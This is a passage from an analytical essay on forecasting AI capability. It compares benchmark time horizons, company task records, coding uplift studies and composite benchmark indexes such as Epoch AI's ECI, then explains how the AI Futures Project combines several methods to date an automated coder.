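A constant gap, even a large one, would only push back a forecast's dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would trail the projections by about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and shifting the curve to the right by a fixed amount won't correct for it.

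This claim relies only on OpenAI's data, since Google has published data for only one period. OpenAI reports success rates for groups of tasks of similar length, which can be converted into rough horizons. The conversion assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles, and treats the two groups as having task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. In October, agents succeeded at 46% of the shorter tasks and 35% of the longer ones. The log-odds were therefore −0.16 and −0.62, a fall of 0.46 per doubling. An 80% success rate has log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is (1.39 + 0.16)/0.46 ≈ 3.4 halvings below 2.8 hours, or about 16 minutes.

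| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out his adjustments. The 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, which fits his argument, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart. So whether progress on real work is falling behind the benchmarks depends heavily on the success rate the forecaster chooses.

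The 80% figure is also much more sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. OpenAI has data on other task lengths too, so a fit to all of it would be steadier. High success rates are also sensitive to failures unrelated to ability. If 10% of requests are impossible as written, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

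The 80% horizon is still more relevant for some targets. A company that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs them to be reliable, and an agent that fails half the time needs someone to check everything it does.

### Problems with the company records

The two kinds of horizon measure task length differently. METR's task lengths are the times that generally skilled programmers take, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI uses an estimate of how long a person would need. If that estimate assumes a researcher who already knows the company's code, adjusting for a tenfold difference in speed would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold.

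Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a similar number, based on judgment. It estimates that, as of March 2026, horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were shorter than METR's by a factor of 2 or 3, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. Naam sees the gap widen in later months, so they could both be right.

Staff also decide which tasks the agents get. OpenAI warns that part of the rise in success rates may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). The effect could be large because success rates differ widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. An agent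 given equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks would succeed 52% of the time. If staff came to trust it and gave it three serving-code tasks for every monitoring task, its success rate would fall to 38.5% with no change in ability.

This bias will raise the success rate if staff learn what agents are good at and lower it if they grow more ambitious. Naam's slow growth could therefore come from harder requests, and OpenAI's doubled success rate from easier ones. A company could settle this by saving a random sample of real tasks and giving it to every new model, with the files restored to their original state each time.

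Success rates also depend on how a company defines success. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the record favours tasks with a clear result. Over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in that report involved at least one human intervention. The November report instead gives rates for tasks that agents complete "on their own", and it uses a different method, so forecasters should not join the two series.

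Nobody outside the companies has checked these numbers. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern,' and Graded Its Own Work* (2026) points out that OpenAI set its target for research automation, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Because it has an interest in impressive numbers, a record showing that agents fail at most multi-hour tasks is somewhat more believable.

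Records of how much staff use AI are easier to collect, but they are worse evidence. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of agent work adds the same amount to the total whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

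### Messier tests and much longer tasks

Naam acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* had both anticipated a gap between benchmarks and real work. The AI Futures Project now relies on coding uplift more than on time horizons, so his criticism applies more to the original scenario than to the project's current forecast.

METR has been adding longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but their ability at tasks a computer can check kept growing exponentially.

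Most benchmarks need answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models by trial and error on tasks with such answers, but this is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction. Benchmark scores can therefore rise faster than ability at tasks that a computer can't check.

Realistic tests are expensive too. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long its tasks take, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and it might be hard to find anyone willing to do it.

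*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* by Normal Tech describes a test in which researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor or artificial data, gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, and left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. The answers couldn't have leaked because the papers were unpublished. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

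But benchmarks can also understate ability. The Redwood Research author estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had earlier expected it to be about 4 times longer. He judged that AI did 3 to 12 months of useful work on two of his own large software projects, though the code quality was low. On such projects an agent can write its own tests and keep fixing the program until it passes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. These are one person's estimates, and he doesn't describe the projects in enough detail for others to repeat them.

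A forecaster can't apply one correction factor to benchmark horizons, because the right correction in 2026 might have been to divide by 30 or to multiply by 20, depending on the task.

### Measuring the effect on people's output

Coding uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, so it avoids the question of which tasks an agent can finish alone. The best way to measure it is a randomised trial. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Because of the random assignment, the tasks with AI were no easier on average than those without, so the difference in time measures the effect of the tools. Developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

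Selection probably lowered the uplift estimates of 1.04 to 1.2 in METR's later study, since AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Suppose half of all developers have an uplift of 1.1 and half have 1.8, for a true average of 1.45. If everyone in the first group takes part but only a quarter of the second, the average among participants is 1.24. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it only makes the comparison fair among participants. The problem also gets worse as AI improves, since a developer loses more by going without it for a day.

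Staff surveys are cheap and can cover the newest internal models, but they rely on self-reported speedups, which METR's first trial showed can be wrong. Two surveys of Anthropic's staff, seven months apart, gave uplifts of 1.25 and 4, but Anthropic selected the respondents differently each time. Between the surveys, uplift minus one grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling about every two months. If the second group contained more heavy users, that explains some of the growth, but we can't tell from the surveys how much.

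In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees gave even higher figures, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which examined the company's data that autumn, treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run.

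OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, each person's output is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as high. This is far below the figure of 4 from people with similar tools. Respondents had to weigh AI against something they value, which probably made them more careful, but the question was hypothetical.

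### Matching the evidence to the target

Whether to rely on benchmark scores or company task records depends on what is being forecast. Benchmark trends are the best evidence for when AI will be able to complete long programming tasks that a computer can check, and they may even predict too late a date. For forecasts of when agents can take over ordinary research, company task records are a better guide to agents' current ability, provided the forecaster states the success rate. These records are a weak guide to the pace of change until a company tests successive models on the same tasks.

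An automated coder would need to handle vague requests as well as tidy ones before a company could dismiss its engineers. The most direct evidence on this is uplift, the factor by which AI raises engineers' productivity, but estimates for 2026 range from 1.04 to 4. If Kokotajlo is right about which estimates are too low and which are too high, a forecaster can treat METR's figure and the staff average as rough bounds on current uplift. The data don't yet show how fast uplift is growing, because the surveys covered different groups of staff and selection distorted METR's later study.

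## How a composite index weights its benchmarks

After choosing benchmarks, a forecaster has to decide how much each one counts. The simplest options are to set the weights by hand or to weight every benchmark equally. The ECI's weights instead follow from a statistical model that Epoch AI fits to the scores. Under any method, a benchmark's actual influence on the index can differ a lot from what the forecaster intended.

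### Weights set by hand

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Version 5.0.1 (November 2026) combines nine benchmarks in four categories, each weighted 25%.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Multi-week business projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
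| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work in the command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics research problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 3,000 | 15% |
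| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard questions in many subjects | 1,000 | 10% |

The weights are public, so anyone who disagrees with them can substitute others. Artificial Analysis does this itself in its indexes for particular professions, where it weights each capability by how often it appears in that profession's real tasks. AutomationBench-AA counts for 35% of the index for strategy and operations but 5% of the one for law. A forecaster interested in an automated coder could set weights the same way, using records of how software engineers spend their time.

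How often a task comes up is a poor measure of how much it matters for replacing someone. An engineer may spend one hour a month on a task that the company can't do without. A weighted average also lets strong scores make up for weak ones. A model that scores 95% on three equally weighted skills and 20% on a fourth averages about 76%, the same as a model that scores 76% on all four. Only the first has a gap that would clearly stop it from working alone.

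Hand-set weights also ignore how precise each benchmark is. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and a weight of 15%, while the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions and a weight of 10%. Treat the tasks as a random sample of all the tasks that the benchmark's makers might have written, and suppose that a model gets half of them right. The standard error is then √(0.25/70) ≈ 6 percentage points for Terminal-Bench-Science and 0.9 points for AA-Omniscience. After multiplying by the weights, Terminal-Bench-Science adds 0.9 points of noise to the index and AA-Omniscience adds 0.09. (Comparisons between two models are less noisy than this, because both models attempt the same tasks.)

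The way a benchmark's scores are scaled also affects its effective weight in the index. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-style rating, which has no maximum, so the firm converts it with the formula (rating − 500)/2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points therefore becomes 5 percentage points, which adds 0.75 points to the index. If the firm had divided by 1000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 index points, the same effect as doubling the benchmark's weight.

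### What a new version does to the scores

Artificial Analysis changed the index's components three times between early September and October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September and unchanged through November, scored 61 on one version and 53 on a later one. By November its score was 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

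When a model's score falls between versions of an index, most of the fall comes from replacing easy tests with hard ones. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that models had saturated, and added GDP.pdf with a weight of 10%. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf, which contributes 3.3 points to its index score. A score of 93% on a saturated benchmark with the same weight would contribute 9.3 points, so replacing that benchmark with GDP.pdf would lower the model's index score by 6 points.

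A forecaster who ignores the index's version number can get the direction of progress wrong. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 63 on version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, the best score was 53 on version 4.3. These scores show a fall of 10 points if they are joined into one series. But Artificial Analysis also gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 51 on version 4.3, so the best score on the same set of tests had risen by 2 points.

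A new version of the index can also change the gap between two models. GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 4.2 and 6 points ahead on version 4.3, which came out only days later. The main changes were that a harder edition of Terminal-Bench replaced the old one and AutomationBench-AA replaced a test of banking conversations. GPT-6 Astra led by 19.2 percentage points on the new Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10% and so accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points. Neither gap is more correct, because the two versions measure different mixtures of work.

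Version 5.0 of this index removed benchmarks that had carried 35% of the weight in version 4.3. A trend in the index is therefore meaningful only if every score comes from the same version, which is hard to arrange over more than a year or two.

### Equal weights

Equal weighting still involves implicit judgments about how much each benchmark should count, because a benchmark's influence on the ranking in a simple average depends on how widely its scores spread. Suppose current models score between 30% and 70% on a coding benchmark and between 94% and 98% on a school mathematics benchmark. Going from the worst score to the best raises the average of the two by 20 points on coding and by 2 points on mathematics, so coding practically determines the ranking.

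The usual correction, dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation, would be a mistake here. It would give every benchmark the same spread, so the 4-point spread in mathematics, which may come largely from faulty questions and luck, would count as much as the 40-point spread in coding. A benchmark gradually loses influence as it saturates if its scores are left uncorrected, but the correction would preserve that influence even though a saturated benchmark contributes mostly noise.

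Equal weights have some statistical support. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The weights were all positive and fairly similar. Among the twelve most important benchmarks, they ranged from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. When benchmark scores rise and fall together this closely, a simple average loses little information. Zhu's success with a plain average of eleven benchmarks also supports equal weighting.

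### How Epoch AI estimates the ECI

A simple average needs every model to have taken the same tests, and few models from different years have. The ECI gets around this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI describes each AI model by one number, its capability C, and each benchmark by a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

This is the same S-shaped curve as for a single question, applied to a whole benchmark. A model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's example is WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles), which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

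Actual scores scatter around the curve, so the next step is to describe the scatter. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which suits scores because it covers only values between 0 and 1. If p is the expected score, the standard deviation is

2s · √(p(1 − p)),

where s is the benchmark's noise term. It equals the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. With s = 0.1, a typical miss is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, but only 4.4 points when it is 95%. Each benchmark has its own s, which Epoch AI estimates from the data. If models' scores on a benchmark often land far from the curve, its s will be large.

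Epoch AI then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise terms together. The method is Bayesian, so it yields a range of plausible values for each, and a model's published ECI is the average of its range. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise of the ECI over time comes from the scores and isn't built into the method.

Benchmark scores alone can't determine the scale of the index. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Neither model has an error interval, although their benchmark scores are as noisy as any others. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to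 these two.

### The weights that the ECI implies

Epoch AI does not publish benchmark weights, but its equations imply them. The formula derived here is a first-order approximation and not Epoch AI's own. It estimates how much one benchmark reveals about one model's capability, assuming the difficulties, slopes and noise terms are known.

If capability rises by one point, the expected score rises by about a · p(1 − p). The noise in the score is 2s · √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the noise by the rise gives the error, in ECI points, of an estimate based on that benchmark alone:

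error ≈ 2s / (a · √(p(1 − p))).

The most precise way to combine independent estimates is to weight each one by 1/error². Leaving out the constant, this gives

weight ∝ a² · p(1 − p) / s².

Doubling the slope quadruples a benchmark's weight, and doubling the noise cuts the weight to a quarter. The term p(1 − p), where p is the expected score, is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so a benchmark loses weight as models approach its maximum.

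For WeirdML and ARC-AGI, assume equal noise. The last column shows how many times WeirdML's weight ARC-AGI carries.

| Model's capability | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI | Relative weight of ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 6.9 |
| 155 | 68% | 88% | 3.3 |
| 165 | 83% | 98% | 0.76 |

At a capability of 145.4, the two expected scores are equal, so the weights differ only because of the slopes, and ARC-AGI's weight is (0.21/0.08)² ≈ 6.9 times WeirdML's. At 165, ARC-AGI is close to saturation and WeirdML isn't, so WeirdML has the larger weight despite its shallower slope. The two weights are equal at about 163, close to Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5.

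Saturation shifts weight from one benchmark to another without anyone choosing to do so. If ARC-AGI measures abstract reasoning and WeirdML measures practical coding, the score of a model with an ECI of 145 depends mostly on reasoning, while at 165 coding matters slightly more. A forecaster who compares the two models is therefore comparing somewhat different mixtures of abilities, even though both scores are on the same scale.

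The approximation is least accurate near the maximum. With s = 0.1, an exact calculation from the beta distribution gives ARC-AGI about 2.0 times WeirdML's weight at 165, instead of 0.76 times. The ratio still falls sharply, from 6.9 to 2.0, but ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, keeps the larger weight. Under the beta distribution, the difference between 98% and 99.9% is quite informative, which is doubtful if a benchmark has even a few faulty questions.

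The assumption about noise has a large effect on the weights. In the original version of the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI used least squares, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious anywhere on the curve. Under least squares, the same derivation gives a weight proportional to a² · p²(1 − p)², and ARC-AGI's relative weight at 165 is only 0.08. By this approximation, moving away from least squares made ARC-AGI, which is nearly saturated, count about nine times as much relative to WeirdML, even though no scores changed.

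A benchmark also has no direct weight in the score of a model that wasn't tested on it. The original index used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model. Developers choose many of the tests they report, so their choices partly determine the weights.

Repeated tests are another problem, because the ECI treats errors on different benchmarks as independent. Epoch AI includes the old and new versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, and a model that is unusually good at mathematics will beat its expected score on both. If the errors on the two versions have a correlation of 0.8, the two scores contain as much information as 2/(1 + 0.8) ≈ 1.1 independent ones, but the ECI counts them as two. The index will then lean towards mathematics, and its error interval will be too narrow.

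These weights reflect only how precisely a benchmark locates a model on the common scale. For example, the ECI includes a set of chess puzzles. If the puzzles have a steep slope and little noise, they can outweigh a noisier test of paid work, even if a forecaster considers paid work more important.

### Whether one number can describe a model

The ECI formula gives each model a single capability, so it can't represent a model that is strong at coding and weak at vision. Epoch AI looked for such patterns in what remained of the scores after removing the main component. The next component had high weights on benchmarks where models operate computers or do office tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

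This second component was barely larger than one would expect from random data, but it fits what outsiders know of Anthropic's priorities, and the original index showed a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

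When models take different tests, a model that is stronger in some domains than others can score higher or lower on the index depending on which tests it took. Suppose a model has a capability of 155 on agentic tasks and 145 on mathematics. Its index is about 152.5 if three quarters of the weight is on agentic tests and the rest is on mathematics, and about 147.5 if the weights are reversed. The 5-point difference is about four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

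The problem is much worse when the scale includes people. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the reverse, and no single scale can produce both orderings. In August 2026, researchers therefore published a version of the index that gives each test-taker four abilities and includes groups of people alongside the models. The expected score still follows an S-shaped curve, but a weighted sum of the four abilities replaces C, and each benchmark has its own four weights.

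The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (mostly old question-answering tests). Forecasts differ greatly depending on the axis. On scientific knowledge, the best models had already passed every human group. On agentic capabilities, they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026, and the trend would take them past a committee of experts by mid-2027. On fluid intelligence, they would match an individual expert in spring 2027 and pass the top human performers only in mid-2028.

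The four-axis index was much better than a one-axis version at predicting scores left out of the fit. Some of that advantage must come from including people, because their results are the ones a single scale can't fit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI models alone need four axes.

The extra axes also require more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. A forecast based on one axis can therefore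 depend on assumptions that have little to do with AI progress.

### Why an ECI point has no natural unit

A deeper objection is that nobody can say equal gains in ECI points are equal gains in capability, however many axes the index has. The size of a point depends on the curve that Epoch AI chose. With temperature, by contrast, going from 20°C to 30°C is the same increase as going from 100°C to 110°C.

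On the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark and a rise from 88% to 95% represent the same gain in capability. If Epoch AI had used the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which is also S-shaped, the second gain would be about 80% as large as the first. With one common asymmetric curve (the complementary log-log), it would be about 56% as large. One curve can fit the scores better than another, but different curves often fit about equally well. As on Zhu's scale, the choice of curve affects the distances between models more than their order.

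The apparent speed of progress therefore depends partly on the unit. Epoch AI found that time horizon was roughly exp(3.69 · C − 4.58), where C is the index score on its original scale. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on that scale, which corresponds to time horizons growing 7.6-fold every year. The same models seem to improve steadily on a chart of the index and ever faster on a chart of time horizons.

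Benchmark makers design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks cover a narrower range of ability, a small improvement in the models can produce a large rise in scores. The ECI can distinguish this from faster progress only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and slope. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI also tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

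A forecaster can still use the ECI by linking it to something with a unit of its own, such as hours or dollars. Stretching the scale then changes the estimated link to match, so predictions within the range of existing data hardly change. Beyond that range, predictions depend on the choice of scale, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another and the data don't determine which to extend.

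### How much a single factor explains

Defenders of a single index can reply that in Epoch AI's analysis, the main component alone captured about half of the variation in scores, and everything after the second component looked like noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared 15 benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, so a model's rank in mathematics is a fairly good predictor of its rank in coding.

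The original index also predicted individual scores well, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. It predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The main factor in Zhu's study accounts for about 79% of the variation (9.53/12).

These numbers aren't directly comparable. Zhu used only configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, while Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores from similar models. Epoch AI's benchmarks also included tests of vision and video. The number of factors varies between studies. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses, in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and Ilić found only one.

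Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores have risen together over several years of models, which also inflates these correlations. A forecaster of general progress over such a period wants to measure that shared rise, and a single index does this well. The correlations are weaker evidence that one number can rank two models released in the same month.

The shared rise in benchmark scores may not continue in the same form. If it comes from one underlying ability, progress on tested skills should carry over to skills that nobody tests. Epoch AI's alternative is a "contingent" world in which developers have to invest in each improvement separately. The index would then rise as long as they kept investing, but it would overstate ability at any work they neglected. Epoch AI regards "Claudiness" as slight evidence for this view, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional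 at advanced mathematics.

Someone forecasting when the automated coder will arrive can test how much this matters by estimating capability twice, once from all the benchmarks and once from only the coding and agentic ones. Both estimates need the same two anchor models, and the comparison should cover several developers, because one company's specialisation could otherwise look like a general trend. If the coding estimate has risen faster, a forecast based on the general index will probably put the automated coder too late.

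## Combining forecasts that rest on different indicators

The ECI can combine dozens of benchmarks because they are all tests that AI models take. Time horizons, revenue and coding uplift measure different things in different units, so they can't sensibly be added together. A forecaster can instead use each indicator to forecast the date of the same event and then combine those forecasts.

### Three ways to date the automated coder

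The AI Futures Project originally used only time horizons to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

All three methods use the same model of AI progress, which tracks "effective compute", or training compute adjusted for better software. Effective compute doubles if a developer learns to get the same capability from half the hardware. In the time-horizon method, the forecaster extends the relationship between effective compute and time horizon to the horizon he thinks an automated coder would have. This gives the effective compute needed for an automated coder, and the model calculates when the leading company will have it. The revenue method works the same way, but uses a guess at the leading company's revenue when the automated coder arrives. In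 the uplift method, the forecaster enters today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model infers the effective compute required.

The advantage of tying revenue to capability instead of to the calendar is that a slowdown in data-centre construction slows the growth of both in the model. The project's earlier *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) projected revenue more crudely, growing it 4.1-fold every year from about $20 billion to $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

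### The uplift calculation

The simple version of the uplift method needs only three inputs. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and T the doubling time of uplift minus one, then

months remaining = T · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's inputs (2, 20 and 5 months) give his 21 months. The table keeps U at 20 and varies the other two inputs.

| Uplift now | Doublings needed | Months, if each takes 5 | Months, if each takes 3.5 |
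|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.25 | 26 | 18 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 13 | 9 |

Halving today's value of (uplift minus one) moves the forecast date back by exactly one doubling time. The target value matters less. The project's full model puts it at 32, but Kokotajlo lowers it to 20 because the model does not account for AIs also being able to do coding tasks in less efficient ways than people do. Using 32 would make the forecast date only 3.5 months later at his doubling time.

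The doubling time of 3.5 months is a corrected figure. The two surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling about every 2 months, but the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the long-term trend of Anthropic's in-house ECI. The AI Futures Project therefore replaced the model's release date with the date when the trend would have reached the model's capability level. The correction in effect dates the model five or six months later, because at 3.5 months per doubling the rise between the surveys would have taken 12.5 months instead of seven.

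This stops one exceptional model from determining the growth rate. It is the right correction if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and later models fall back to the old trend. If it instead began a faster trend, 2 months is closer to the truth, and going from an uplift of 2 to 20 would take 8.5 months instead of 15.

Exaggeration by Anthropic's staff doesn't necessarily distort the doubling time. If they always report twice the true value of uplift minus one, the starting value is wrong but the growth rate is still right. A lack of enthusiasts can't explain the first group's low figure, because its respondents were some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Kokotajlo still uses a doubling time of 5 months, partly because Lifland and another researcher he respects, Ryan Greenblatt, think uplift is growing more slowly than the surveys suggest.

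METR (2026) estimated uplift from output instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a line of code was worth as much as before, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output in every economic model METR considered. For example, in a Cobb–Douglas model where coding originally takes half of a researcher's time, 8 times as much code with no other change multiplies output by 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. Coding is only part of research, so the uplift on coding alone would be higher, which suggests a starting value above 2. But AI may write longer or worse code than people did, in which case the increase in lines would overstate the increase in useful work.

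The full model, in which the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more coding and speeds up AI research, gives an earlier date than the simple calculation. In the comments on the August update, a reader quoted the AI Futures Project's website as giving a median of October 2027 for the uplift method with Kokotajlo's inputs, seven months before the simple version's May 2028. The 10th and 90th percentiles were November 2026 and May 2031, so even a single method leaves four and a half years of uncertainty.

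### Why uplift gets the most weight

The forecasters favour uplift mainly because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an automated coder would provide. To illustrate with invented ranges, suppose an automated coder might need a time horizon of between one month of work (167 hours) and ten years (20,000 hours). That range covers 6.9 doublings, so at 4 months per doubling the forecast spans 28 months. An uplift between 10 and 40 gives a span of only 11 months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. A tenfold range of revenue gives about 15 months if revenue grows sixfold a year, the middle of the forecasters' range of 5 to 7. The real uncertainty about time horizons may be even larger, since the forecasters aren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

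They also think the growth of uplift minus one is closer to exponential than the growth of time horizons. Many forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before, but they disagree strongly about how much less. A horizon of 20 hours reaches about ten years of work after ten doublings. These take 40 months at a constant 4 months each, but only 26 if the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The same acceleration shortens Kokotajlo's uplift forecast only from 21 months to 18, because uplift has far fewer doublings to go.

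The forecasters grant that time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does. The difficulty of measuring uplift has already made their estimates less accurate. The AI Futures Project admits that *AI 2027* overestimated early-2025 uplift because METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, had not yet come out.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* was less enthusiastic about revenue, calling it "nonzero evidence" and warning that revenue trends change all the time. One possible threshold, raised in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was that revenue from AI coding would soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers. Readers of the August update pointed out that trial projects and generous financing can raise revenue without any gain in capability, while competition between equally good models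 can keep revenue low as capability rises.

One reader also objected to the uplift method itself, because uplift measures how much people achieve with AI, whereas an automated coder is defined by what AI achieves without people. Let H be the output of the engineers without AI, A the output of the AI without engineers, and B the output of both together. Uplift is B/H, and a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI once A is larger than H. At an uplift of 20, H is 5% of B, so A needs to be only slightly more than 5% of B. But if the work includes an essential step that only people can do, A is zero and the AI does not meet this condition at any uplift.

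The project replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding until it can do everything, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how close it is to that point. The full model has this assumption built in, because the share of coding tasks that AI can do in the model eventually reaches 100%. The uplift method will give too early a date if the last few tasks turn out to be much harder than the rest.

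Each forecaster sets his own weights for the three methods (uplift, time horizon and revenue). They published the weights only as a chart, but a reader who quoted the website gave uplift's weight in Kokotajlo's forecast as 49.9%.

### Mixing distributions and averaging dates

The AI Futures Project combines its three methods in a weighted mixture rather than averaging their dates. With a weight of 50% on uplift, half of the simulated futures in the combined forecast come from the uplift method and the rest from the other two.

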